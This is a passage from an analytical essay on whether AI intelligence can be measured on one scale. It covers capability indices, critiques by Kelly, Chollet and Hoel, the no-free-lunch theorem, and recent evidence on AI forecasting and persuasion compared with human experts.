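The method would give every model a single number even if abilities were unrelated, because it assumes a single capability from the start. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is false and say they made it for simplicity. The number's usefulness therefore depends on what it predicts. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, it accounts for an average of 81% of the variation in scores. It also predicts fairly well the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person. A single number can evidently summarize current models usefully, though not completely.

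Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, objects that modelling assumptions determine the size of the intervals on the scale. He compares the index to IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 need not be the same amount of intelligence as the step from 115 to 130. This is a serious problem for claims that AI is improving at a steady or accelerating rate, but not for a single scale in the sense that Kelly denies, which only has to rank minds.

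### What the index fails to predict

Ho and colleagues looked at the scores their method got wrong. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than predicted and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, which involves images, Gemini models scored higher than predicted and several Claude models scored lower.

In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Greg Burnham ran a principal component analysis on the data behind the index. The first component captured about half the variation and gave positive weights to the benchmarks. The second was only borderline significant. It seemed to him to combine skill at carrying out tasks on a computer with weakness in vision and perhaps mathematics. A colleague recognized this pattern as Claude's, and the five models that scored highest on the component were all Claude models.

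The pattern has partly lasted. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that Claude models still do better in software than their general score suggests, while Opus 4.6 and 4.7 are within one point of their general score in mathematics.

Burnham offers two explanations for the dominant first component. In a "deep" world, models have one underlying ability, and improving it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, which all improve because customers want them and developers pay for the work. The benchmark scores would look much the same in both. This is Thomson's problem again, except that AI developers can observe how much work each improvement takes. Burnham considers Claudiness slight evidence for the contingent world and thinks the heavy spending on specialised training data may be stronger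 evidence.

In the deep world, Kelly's picture of separate kinds of thinking is wrong about AI, at least for the abilities that benchmarks test. In the contingent world, he is right that the kinds are separate, but machines can still overtake people in one kind after another. Burnham expects broad improvement to continue in that world for as long as developers can afford it.

The choice of benchmarks also determines what "general" means. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would in effect double its weight without any change in the models. Epoch AI had to add 34 benchmarks to build a separate cybersecurity index because, as its *Domain-specific ECI* explains, the general index contained almost none on that subject. The general index therefore provides little direct evidence about cybersecurity ability, which matters a great deal in discussions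 of AI risk.

### The case against any single quantity

Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that no choice of tests and weights could be the right one. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. The wider the range of goals and environments, the more general the intelligence. Because there are vast numbers of both, intelligence varies along a vast number of dimensions. Humans can cope with only a small part of this range of goals and environments. For example, they could not carry out their usual plans at the bottom of the sea.

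They argue that for any formula that scores intelligence, someone could write another that is about as plausible and gives a very different answer. For example, a formula might list every type of task, weight each by importance, and combine a system's results into a single score of 3.56. It could even penalise serious incompetence at important tasks, however well the system did elsewhere, and the objection would still apply. Using human abilities as the standard doesn't help, in their view, because that only favours what our species happens to be good at.

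They accept that a real, measurable capacity underlying performance in many domains would partly solve the problem, but they doubt that one exists. They also say that reducing intelligence to one scale loses a huge amount of information to the extent that its dimensions correlate weakly. The measured dimensions correlate strongly among current AI models, so comparing one model with another on a single scale loses less information than their paper suggests. Comparing a model with a person this way could still lose a lot.

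Their conclusions about testing do not depend on settling this. If AI systems have unfamiliar patterns of strength and weakness, one absurd mistake is poor evidence that a system lacks general intelligence. Researchers can make an image classifier mislabel a photograph by altering it in ways that nobody would notice. People fall for optical illusions, and we do not conclude that they are unintelligent, so these errors do not prove that such systems understand nothing, as critics have claimed. Likewise, an excellent result on an IQ test is weak evidence about a machine's other abilities, even if it is useful evidence about a person's, because the correlations that make the test informative were found in people.

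### GPT-5 in ten domains

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) takes the approach that Chilson and Schwitzgebel call arbitrary, but reports the separate scores as well as the total. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It uses ten domains from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, each worth up to 10 percentage points, and leaves out physical and sensory abilities such as touch and smell.

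| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory: storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory: retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "jagged" profile. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and none for storing new long-term memories. The table shows only the unevenness below the level of an educated adult, because each domain is capped at 10 points and a model gets no credit for going far beyond that level.

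In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) objects to the equal weights. A system that scored 90% for speed and 0% for memory storage would earn nine points from those two domains, though he doubts that anything unable to retain new information should count as generally intelligent. GPT-5 scores 57% with equal weights, but it would score 32% if memory storage counted for half and the other nine domains shared the rest equally. It would score zero if the total were a geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root.

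GPT-4 would score 15% under the first of these rules and zero under the second. Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right that the number is arbitrary, but neither rule puts GPT-4 ahead of GPT-5, and no choice of positive weights could, because GPT-5 matches it in three domains and beats it in the other seven.

### People and models on the same tests

People and AI models are much harder to rank together. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab had difficulty placing both on Epoch's scale. Most people do nearly perfectly on abstract visual puzzles and barely better than chance on hard science questions, while many models do the reverse, so no single index can reproduce both results.

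*A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, 2026) therefore gave every model and every group of people four ability scores instead of one. The four scores predicted results left out of the analysis much better than a single score did. At the end of August 2026, the best models were probably ahead of every human group in scientific knowledge. On one set of graduate-level questions, the best model scored 95%, compared with 81% for experts in the subject. The Lab cautions that high scores on such tests depend more on breadth of recall than on the ability to do science. On the abstract puzzles, the best models had probably passed the average person, but human experts were still ahead. On long practical tasks, models were roughly level with a skilled generalist.

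These estimates are uncertain because only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark had a score. The researchers had to fill the gaps with assumptions, for example that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything. Four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently, and in those runs the average person was still ahead of the models on puzzles. But the contrast between knowledge and puzzles also appears in the raw scores, so it does not depend on the four-axis model.

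Strong correlations among AI models are quite compatible with this contrast, as a small invented example shows.

| Test-taker | Knowledge | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 40 | 10 |
| Model 2 | 60 | 20 |
| Model 3 | 80 | 30 |
| Human | 50 | 90 |

The three models' scores have a correlation of 1, so one factor explains all the variation between them. Each model still has an uneven profile, which the factor cannot show because it reflects only differences between the models. For the same reason, the zeros for memory storage in the AGI table would contribute nothing to a factor analysis of GPT-4 and GPT-5, although they are one of the largest differences between those models and people.

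The perfect ordering of the models also doesn't determine where the human belongs in it. Whether model 3 ranks above the human depends on how the two tests are weighted, as it did for machine A. The weights would stop mattering if the models kept improving along the same line. The seventh model would score 70 on puzzles, and the tenth would score 100 and beat the human at both tests, though its profile would still be as lopsided as the first model's.

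## The claim that no mind is general-purpose

Kelly's second heresy gives a reason to doubt that AI models can keep improving until they beat people at every test. He holds that humans do not have general-purpose minds and that AIs won't either. Kelly writes that our mind is stuck in a corner of the space of all possible minds because it evolved to keep one species alive on one planet. Engineers could build a "Swiss-army knife" mind that does many things passably, but it would do none of them very well. He bases this on the engineering maxim that nobody can optimise every dimension of a design at once, which he takes to mean that a general-purpose mind must lose to specialists at each of their specialities.

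Even if this is right, a superintelligence only has to outperform people, as Felten pointed out, not the best specialist machines. The claim that human minds are not general-purpose makes the same claim about AIs less reassuring. If evolution shaped human minds for survival, it did not shape them for writing software or designing drugs, so a machine could beat us at both without being the best possible machine at either.

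### Chollet's and Hoel's versions

Two essays from 2017 make the case more forcefully. François Chollet, who created the deep-learning software Keras, argued that general intelligence does not exist and that an intelligence explosion therefore cannot happen. Yudkowsky quotes the essay at length in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion*, which his institute, MIRI, published in December 2017. Chollet observed that every known intelligent system is highly specialised. The AIs of the time specialised in tasks such as playing Go or classifying images, octopuses specialise in being octopuses, and humans specialise in being human. He doubted that a newborn human brain in an octopus's body would survive more than a few days at the bottom of the sea.

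Chollet argued that nobody can make an agent much more intelligent just by improving its brain, just as speeding up one conveyor belt does not raise a factory's output. The agent's body, surroundings and upbringing would have to improve too. He held that most human intelligence is stored outside our heads, in books, tools and institutions. He concluded that it would take a civilisation to produce a superhuman AI, and that this AI could not produce a better one alone.

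The neuroscientist Erik Hoel turned Kelly's maxim into a principle covering both evolution and engineering in "Superintelligence is a free lunch", which he published in July 2017 and later updated for his newsletter, The Intrinsic Perspective. Hoel asks the reader to imagine a superorganism that is fitter in every environment than anything living there. It would have to withstand more heat than the bacteria around deep-sea vents and hunt better than a pack of orcas. He argues that we can define such a creature but could not build it, because whatever makes an organism fitter in one environment tends to make it less fit in others. He thinks the same is true of a mind that plays perfect Go, bluffs at poker, factors huge numbers and plans world domination. He also mentions research by Julian Togelius, who tested several simple AIs on various computer games and found that none did well on all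 of them.

Hoel's superorganism has to beat the best specialist in every habitat, which is far more than a superintelligence has to do. The closer biological comparison is a newly arrived species outcompeting a native one, which happens often. Grey squirrels could not survive near a deep-sea vent, but they have displaced red squirrels across most of England.

A reader of Hoel's essay raised a related objection. There may be a point beyond which any gain in one ability means a loss in another, but humans could be far from it. The speed of light is an absolute limit, yet machines can still be very fast by human standards. Hoel has since conceded that single AI agents now do well at many tasks, and he expects to see human-equivalent general AI in his lifetime, but he still thinks true superintelligence is impossible. A principle about trade-offs does not explain why the limit should be so close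 to the human level.

### What the no-free-lunch theorem proves

Chollet and Hoel both appeal to the no-free-lunch theorem, though Hoel says he does not want to rely on the mathematics itself. David Wolpert proved the version for learning in the 1990s, and he and William Macready proved one for search. The learning version concerns a finite set of items, each with a true label of yes or no. A learning algorithm is given the labels of some items and predicts the rest. Every algorithm gets exactly half of the unseen labels right on average, if every possible way of labelling the items is weighted equally. In the search version, all methods that never try the same point twice do equally well on average across every possible function they might search.

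*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates the learning version with bowls of oatmeal. Each bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds. Suppose someone has tried six kinds and found none of them tasty. Each of the other two may be tasty or not, so there are four possible combinations, and a learner could predict any of them. The table shows how many of the two kinds each prediction gets right under each combination.

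| Prediction: are the two kinds tasty? | Truth: no, no | Truth: no, yes | Truth: yes, no | Truth: yes, yes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No, no | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| No, yes | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Yes, no | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Yes, yes | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Every prediction gets half the labels right on average, so it makes no difference how the person reasons from the first six bowls to the last two. The same is true for any number of unseen items. With *n* unseen items there are 2<sup>*n*</sup> possible labellings. Any one item is a yes in half of them and a no in the other half, so any guess about it is right in half of them. Since this holds for each item, guesses about all the items are also half right on average. This is true whatever labels the algorithm saw beforehand, so it is still true after averaging over those labels.

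The proof depends on equal weighting. This treats a world in which the seventh bowl resembles the first six as no more likely than one in which it doesn't, which amounts to assuming that nothing can be learned from experience. Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite earlier critics who pointed out that learning is impossible in such a universe, and they argue that anyone who uses equal weighting to call all algorithms equivalent has to justify it. Wolpert does not claim that the real world is like this. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), he calls the uniform average a tool for proving other results and says that nobody should read the theorems as advocating it.

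Sterkenburg and Grünwald think a weaker conclusion holds even without the equal weighting: no algorithm can learn successfully from data alone in every possible situation. Each algorithm must favour some patterns over others, so it will fail on some conceivable problems. This rules out a mind that is good at literally everything, but not one that is better than people at everything people care about.

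### Yudkowsky's reply to Chollet

Yudkowsky's main reply is that the real world presents only a small and very regular subset of the possible problems, so a mind can be general enough for practical purposes without being able to solve them all. He begins with a rule for predicting a coin that may be biased. If the coin has come up heads *M* times and tails *N* times, and every bias was equally likely at the start, then:

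chance of heads on the next toss = (*M* + 1) ÷ (*M* + *N* + 2)

After a thousand heads in a row, the rule gives a 99.9% chance of another head. Someone who thought every sequence of heads and tails equally likely would still say 50%.

The same rule can show how much accuracy a player gives up by using a general method. One player knows that a coin comes up heads 73% of the time and so always guesses heads. Another player knows nothing about the coin and follows the rule, guessing whichever side has come up more often so far.

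| Coin's chance of heads | Specialist's long-run score | Generalist's long-run score |
|---|---|---|
| 73% | 73% | 73% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 7% | 7% | 93% |

The generalist makes a few extra mistakes while it learns about the coin. After that, it does as well as the specialist on the coin the specialist was made for, and far better on the third coin. As the theorem implies, the generalist also does terribly on some sequences, such as one where each flip lands on the side seen less often so far, but ordinary coins don't behave that way.

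Yudkowsky ranks several predictors by how wide a range of regular worlds they can handle. A person is more general than the coin rule because they can spot a repeating pattern such as heads, tails, tails, while the rule would only estimate that heads come up a third of the time. He places Solomonoff induction above the person. It is an idealised method that could learn any pattern a short computer program can generate, though no real computer could run it. He sees no sharp break in this ordering at the human level.

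Wolpert warns that showing real problems are not uniformly distributed does not, by itself, show which algorithm will do well on them, because the algorithm's biases have to match the patterns that actually occur. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, argue that a preference for simple answers matches those patterns in all interesting domains. Wolpert objects that work of this kind merely assumes a world in which this preference works well. He is right that no proof can settle whether our world is like that, so answering the question requires evidence about the world.

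There is good evidence that real-world data suit learners with a preference for simplicity. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) measure a dataset's complexity by the length of the shortest program that reproduces it. Almost all possible datasets are nearly incompressible, since at most one string of bits in about 500,000 can be shortened by 20 bits or more. Real datasets, however, compress a great deal. The researchers also took tables of data on subjects such as flight delays and clicks on adverts, rearranged them as images, and gave them to neural networks designed for computer vision. Although the data were not visual, the networks learned them well enough for the researchers to prove useful limits on the networks' error. Even a design made for one purpose evidently relies on regularities that unrelated problems share.

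### Humans, chimpanzees and the Moon

Yudkowsky also argues that Chollet's reasoning would rule out people as well. Averaged over all possible problems, humans do no better than chimpanzees, yet humans have walked on the Moon. Evolution never prepared anyone for that, but the Moon has enough in common with the Earth that learning from experience still works there. People also learn to drive cars and fly aeroplanes, and Yudkowsky expects they could learn to steer an octopus-like robot from a console. If the instincts that control our limbs could not manage eight arms, people could train a machine-learning program to do it.

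Chollet could answer that it took a civilisation with centuries of stored knowledge, not a single brain, to get to the Moon. He says himself that a clever human raised in the jungle is only a hairless ape. This is a good point about what individuals can do, but it does not restore the comparison with chimpanzees, who have never accumulated such knowledge. A machine could also start with our stored knowledge. Yudkowsky adds that groups of people combine their intelligence poorly. In Kasparov versus the World, Kasparov beat thousands of players who were coordinating online. AlphaGo Zero taught itself Go in three days and surpassed everything people had learned about the game.

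AlphaGo Zero shows that accumulated human skill need not be a limit, but Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, and a program can easily play itself millions of times. In 2017, Yudkowsky saw no strong reason why scientific reasoning should be different in kind, but this was a guess, and he acknowledged that someone might argue against it. His objection to Chollet's claim about bodies and surroundings was stronger. Every mind needs some experience before it can handle a new situation, but that doesn't mean it needs a lot of experience, or that getting it takes decades.

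Chollet's position had shifted by 2019. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, he called for precise measures of "human-like general intelligence", whose existence he had denied two years earlier, and introduced the visual puzzles that became the ARC-AGI benchmark. The paper defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its prior knowledge and how much it has practised. He still thought minds were specialised and described human intelligence as general only "in a limited sense", but he now treated generality as a measurable matter of degree, which is close to what Yudkowsky had argued.

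### LeCun against Hassabis

The dispute resurfaced in December 2025, when Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that general intelligence does not exist and that human generality is an illusion. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, his main example was chess, at which he said humans "suck" because we lack the memory to search through enough moves. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that any finite system must specialise to some extent, but argued that brains and large AI models can in principle learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He found it more remarkable that humans, who evolved to hunt and gather, invented chess than that they play it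 imperfectly.

LeCun and three co-authors answered in February 2026 with *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They take universal intelligence to mean acting intelligently in every computable environment, and they read Hassabis as using "general" to mean able to adapt to any computable task, given the time and resources. They deny that humans have either ability, because a brain has limited time, memory and attention and so can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. In their view, we feel general because we cannot perceive our blind spots. They even deny that Magnus Carlsen, the strongest human player, is good at chess, except by human standards, because writing a program that plays far better is not particularly difficult.

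They are right that one can infer little about a system's performance from what it can do in principle. An ordinary laptop with unlimited memory and time could run any program, including any learning program, and nobody would call it a general intelligence for that reason. Kelly made the same point in 2017, writing that all computation is equivalent only if one ignores time. But "general" has a third meaning, closer to how most people use the word. A mind can be general in practice, meaning that it can learn many real-world tasks to a high standard in a reasonable time. Humans are much more general in this sense than chimpanzees, even if both can solve only a small part of all possible problems.

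LeCun and his co-authors don't dispute that kind of generality, and they want machines to have more of it than people. They propose that the field aim for "superhuman adaptable intelligence", AI that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do and to do useful tasks that humans cannot. A system that had finished adapting to all those tasks would satisfy Bostrom's definition of superintelligence. LeCun rejects the warnings about AI for other reasons, including his view that intelligence does not create a desire to dominate. Despite their quarrel, he and Hassabis also agree to some extent about present systems. At Davos a month later, according to Fortune (2026), Hassabis said that today's AI was "nowhere near" human-level general intelligence.

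### General and specialised systems

AI systems have become much less specialised since Kelly and Chollet wrote. Goldblum and colleagues describe how engineers once built separate methods by hand for finding topics in text and for picking out shapes in images. Neural networks replaced these methods, at first with a different design for each kind of data, but one design, the transformer, now handles every kind. Engineers may still train a separate transformer for each job, so a shared design is weaker evidence against Kelly than a single system would be. Large language models, however, are single systems that do many jobs. GPT-5 earned full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, two of the ten domains that Hendrycks and colleagues tested.

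There is still a strong case for specialists. Goldfeder and colleagues cite AlphaFold, which DeepMind built to predict protein shapes and which set a new standard of accuracy. They argue that an AI asked to fold both proteins and laundry is very unlikely to match a protein specialist unless it develops specialised internal parts. Another example is the chess engine, which uses all its computing power to search and evaluate positions. A language model on the same hardware would be very unlikely to play as well.

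But that comparison holds the hardware equal, and a system must trade one ability for another only when its resources are fixed. Suppose ten specialists each have 10 units of computing power for one task. A general system with 100 units could give each task 10 and match them all, and one with 200 could beat them all. If some of what it learns helps with several tasks, it needs less computing power. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks share a structure, though they warn that it can do harm when the tasks compete for the same capacity. They also argue, correctly, that a system that spread its energy over infinitely many tasks would have almost none for each, but the list of tasks in which a machine might compete with people is finite.

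A general system does not have to match the specialists, either, if it can use them. A language model connected to a chess engine can pass on each position and play the engine's move. The combined system plays as well as the engine, apart from the time the exchange takes, and keeps all the model's other abilities. Goldfeder and colleagues recommend something similar for demanding work such as medicine: building the strongest available specialists and combining them where needed. This approach is sensible, but it undermines Kelly's use of the trade-off, because a general system can gain a specialist's performance without giving up its other abilities.

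People can use chess engines too, and a person and a machine that both follow the same engine's advice will play equally well. A machine would gain an advantage by choosing the right tool more reliably, using it faster, or building a new one when none is suitable. These are general skills, and a machine better at them than people could beat us at many specialised tasks without being a specialist in any of them.

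## The claims that humans are near the limit and that thinking cannot replace experiment

Kelly's last three heresies concern limits on any mind, general or specialised. The third heresy is about cost. Kelly accepts that a computer could in principle imitate human thought, but argues that only something very like living brain tissue could do so in real time. He adds that the closer engineers came to making such tissue, the more sensible it would be to make a human instead, since that takes nine months. He may be right, which would be bad news for anyone who hopes to copy human minds into computers. It matters much less for AI risk because, as Felten argued on the Princeton CITP blog, a superintelligence does not have to be human-like or unlimited. Kelly himself thinks AI's main asset is that it thinks differently from people.

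### Whether humans could already be at the maximum

Kelly's fourth heresy is that intelligence has limits. He asks why humans could not already be at the maximum, or close to it. He argues by analogy that because temperature and speed are finite, reason is probably finite too. But an absolute limit can be far above the human level, as the speed of light is far above the speed at which humans can run. A limit that high on intelligence would still allow the superhuman AI that the AI risk argument requires.

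Kelly's own examples of the calculator and the squirrel also show that we are not at the maximum in everything. His question is still a good one for abilities in which nothing has yet beaten us, but the answer may differ from one ability to another.

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that machines have far surpassed people at chess, but they expect such cases to be rare. Many real-world tasks involve irreducible error, which nobody can avoid because events are partly random, and they think people are already close to that limit. They make the testable prediction that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the people work in teams and have simple automated tools. They predict the same for persuading others to act against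 their own interests.

They also see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people who have AI to help them. *AI is not normal technology*, a critical reply on the forum LessWrong, objects that this is true by definition, since it credits every improvement in AI to the human who uses it. The reply compares this view to Garry Kasparov's response after he lost to the computer Deep Blue in 1997. Kasparov promoted teams of one person and one computer, which he said could beat the strongest computer alone. By about 2013, according to the reply, the human no longer added anything. The chess example shows that a person with a machine may eventually be no better than the machine alone, though it can't show what will happen in politics or business.

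### Forecasting

Irreducible error has an exact meaning in forecasting. Forecasters often use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that doesn't. Lower scores are better. If an event's real chance is *q* and someone forecasts *p*, the expected score is:

expected score = *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)<sup>2</sup>

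The first term is the irreducible error, and the second comes from the forecaster's mistake. For an event with a 70% chance, a forecast of 60% scores 0.22 on average, while a perfect forecast of 70% scores 0.21. If human experts are usually this close, a superintelligence could do only slightly better.

But the "real chance" depends on what a forecaster can find out. Suppose half the events that look 70% likely are in fact 90% likely, the other half are 50% likely, and an obscure report reveals which are which. Someone who reads the report can score 0.17 on average, below the apparent limit. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) gives examples from Preseen, an AI forecasting company the author works with. Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and monitored Vatican newsletters for the Pope's travel plans for another. The author, a forecaster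 himself, says such systems can do research in half an hour that would take him a week.

Human forecasters did better than bots in direct comparisons until recently. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), which reviews analyses by the forecasting site Metaculus, reports four contests between a team of professional forecasters and a team of the best bots. A negative score means the bots did worse.

| Quarter | Bots' score against the professionals | 95% confidence interval |
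|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |

The professionals won every one of these contests, which used bots from 2024 and early 2025, though their lead at the end of 2024 could have been due to chance. In May 2026 the professionals still led individual bots on the site's continuous ranking, and a straight-line projection showed simple bots overtaking them around June 2027.

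Two months later, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that AI had probably caught up with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions. On ForecastBench, the institute's test for comparing the two, systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind came so close to the superforecasters that chance could explain the difference. On questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites, Cassi's system ranked slightly above the superforecasters' median forecast, which no AI had done before.

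The superforecasters had last made predictions for this test in 2024, so the institute had to estimate how they would have done on later questions. It acknowledges that this estimate becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that the superforecasters had worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, whereas they normally discuss questions and revise their answers. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the outcome, but its objection is serious because Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction was specifically about teams, and ForecastBench did not test a team.

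Another difficulty is that the test shows AI systems the market price for some questions. Good Judgment points out that forecasts from an earlier model, GPT-4.5, correlated at 0.994 with the prices it saw, which suggests that it mostly copied them. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, found that as of 11 August 2026, 442 of the test's 527 forecasters had done worse than the market price. None had done better by more than chance could explain among that many forecasters. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect this result if the best people, machines and markets were all near the same limit. But it could also occur if some people or machines were slightly better than the market and the test had too few questions to prove it.

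According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time on 5 September 2026, and other AIs came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. One season is a small sample, however. While the tournament was still running, Telling the Future compared such successes to exhibition results rather than strict head-to-head contests.

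Hindustan Times also reports that the firm FutureSearch had gained 6% since June on a $100,000 portfolio of bets that its AI rated as mispriced. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months. Consistent profits would show that market prices contain errors that a machine can find. The developer's return is weak evidence of this because it was the sixth-best in the history of the betting market Kalshi, and the best results among many accounts will include lucky ones.

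People still seem to be better than AI at conditional questions, such as how an election victory would change the chance of a stock market crash. Planning a course of action requires answering such questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that, about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found AI significantly worse at them. Experts there thought AI had improved since then but was still behind the top superforecasters.

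Nobody has shown that AI meaningfully outperforms a trained human team, so Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting has not failed. But the human lead has shrunk a great deal, and their argument implies that AI should stop improving at about its current level. The institute plans a new round with superforecasters in autumn 2026, which should give a better comparison. People will also improve if they use these systems. In one study of 991 people, an assistant based on GPT-4 Turbo made their forecasts 24–28% more accurate.

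### Persuasion

The evidence on persuasion is much clearer. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a policy for the United Kingdom from 0 to 100, exchanged messages for about 14 minutes with a person or an AI arguing for it, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

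Most groups of human persuaders competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and they chose the policies they thought they could argue for best. The table shows how far each group shifted opinion compared with the control group, and how much further AI shifted it.

| Human persuaders | Preparation | Shift (points) | AI's lead (points) |
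|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | A week's notice of the policies | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8 hours of paid research and 1.5 hours of practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The debaters who returned for coaching | 16 hours of paid research and 7 hours of practice | 9.7 | 4.1 |

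AI was more persuasive than every human group. It also won over 48% of the participants who initially opposed the policy, compared with 24–34% for the human groups. The researchers estimated each person's effect separately, because averages could have hidden a few people who were as persuasive as AI. The most persuasive person, a coached debater, shifted opinion by an estimated 9.9 points, while AI's average was 13.9.

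The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made 54% more factual claims, but their persuasiveness rose by about one point, which could have been chance.

AI's advantage came largely from speed. A debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while AI produced 294 words in under a second. When the researchers made AI write at roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The slower AI also made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, better than the number of accurate claims did.

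This gives Narayanan and Kapoor some support. Per word, AI was no more persuasive than the best-prepared people, as one would expect if both were near a limit on how convincing a short message can be. But nobody has to limit AI's writing speed outside an experiment. Writing at superhuman speed is also a superhuman ability, and here it was enough to beat experts.

In the fourth experiment, AI and 18 professional canvassers asked participants to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers' firm had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased donations by 6.6 pence per person and AI increased them by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*, called the results of the four experiments "definitive", but noted that people could match an AI under artificial constraints.

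They are strong evidence about persuasion in text, but they do not test Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, which was about persuading people to act against their own interests. Changing one's opinion of a policy requires no sacrifice. Giving away part of a small bonus does, but Narayanan and Kapoor had already discounted a similar test in their essay because people often give to charity of their own accord. *AI is not normal technology* cites suicides linked to chatbots as evidence against them. These cases are much closer to the prediction, but they include no comparison with skilled human persuaders.

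The effects also faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after most of the conversations about policy. Among those who replied, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too little to distinguish from zero. Neither had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. A single conversation therefore has little lasting influence, though repeated conversations might have more. The participants were strangers to their persuaders, and a friend or family doctor might do better than the experts.

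### Whether AI is improving exponentially

Kelly also argues that AI is not improving exponentially. In 2017 he found no evidence that its performance doubled at regular intervals, though the resources that went into it did grow exponentially. He asked the inventor Ray Kurzweil, perhaps the best-known believer in exponential progress, about this. Kurzweil replied that AI advances in levels, and that each level requires exponentially more computation and complexity than the last. Exponential growth in resources therefore adds levels at a steady rate. Kelly called this almost the opposite of an intelligence explosion.

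Researchers now have measures of progress that Kelly lacked, and two of the best known seem to conflict. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR reported in January 2026 that the time horizon had doubled about every 89 days since 2024, although it later lowered its values for recent models by up to 20%. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from dozens of benchmarks, has risen by a roughly constant 14 or 15 points a year.

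| Model | Release | METR's time horizon (minutes) | Epoch's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 | 126 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 | 150 |

Between these two models, the time horizon doubled almost six times and the index rose by 24 points, or about four points per doubling. METR's correction changes this only slightly. The same progress therefore looks exponential when measured in minutes and linear when measured in index points.

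Kelly's comparison of intelligence to loudness helps explain why. Decibels are a logarithmic unit, so adding 10 decibels multiplies the power of a sound by ten. If a sound gains 10 decibels every minute, its loudness in decibels rises linearly while its power grows exponentially.

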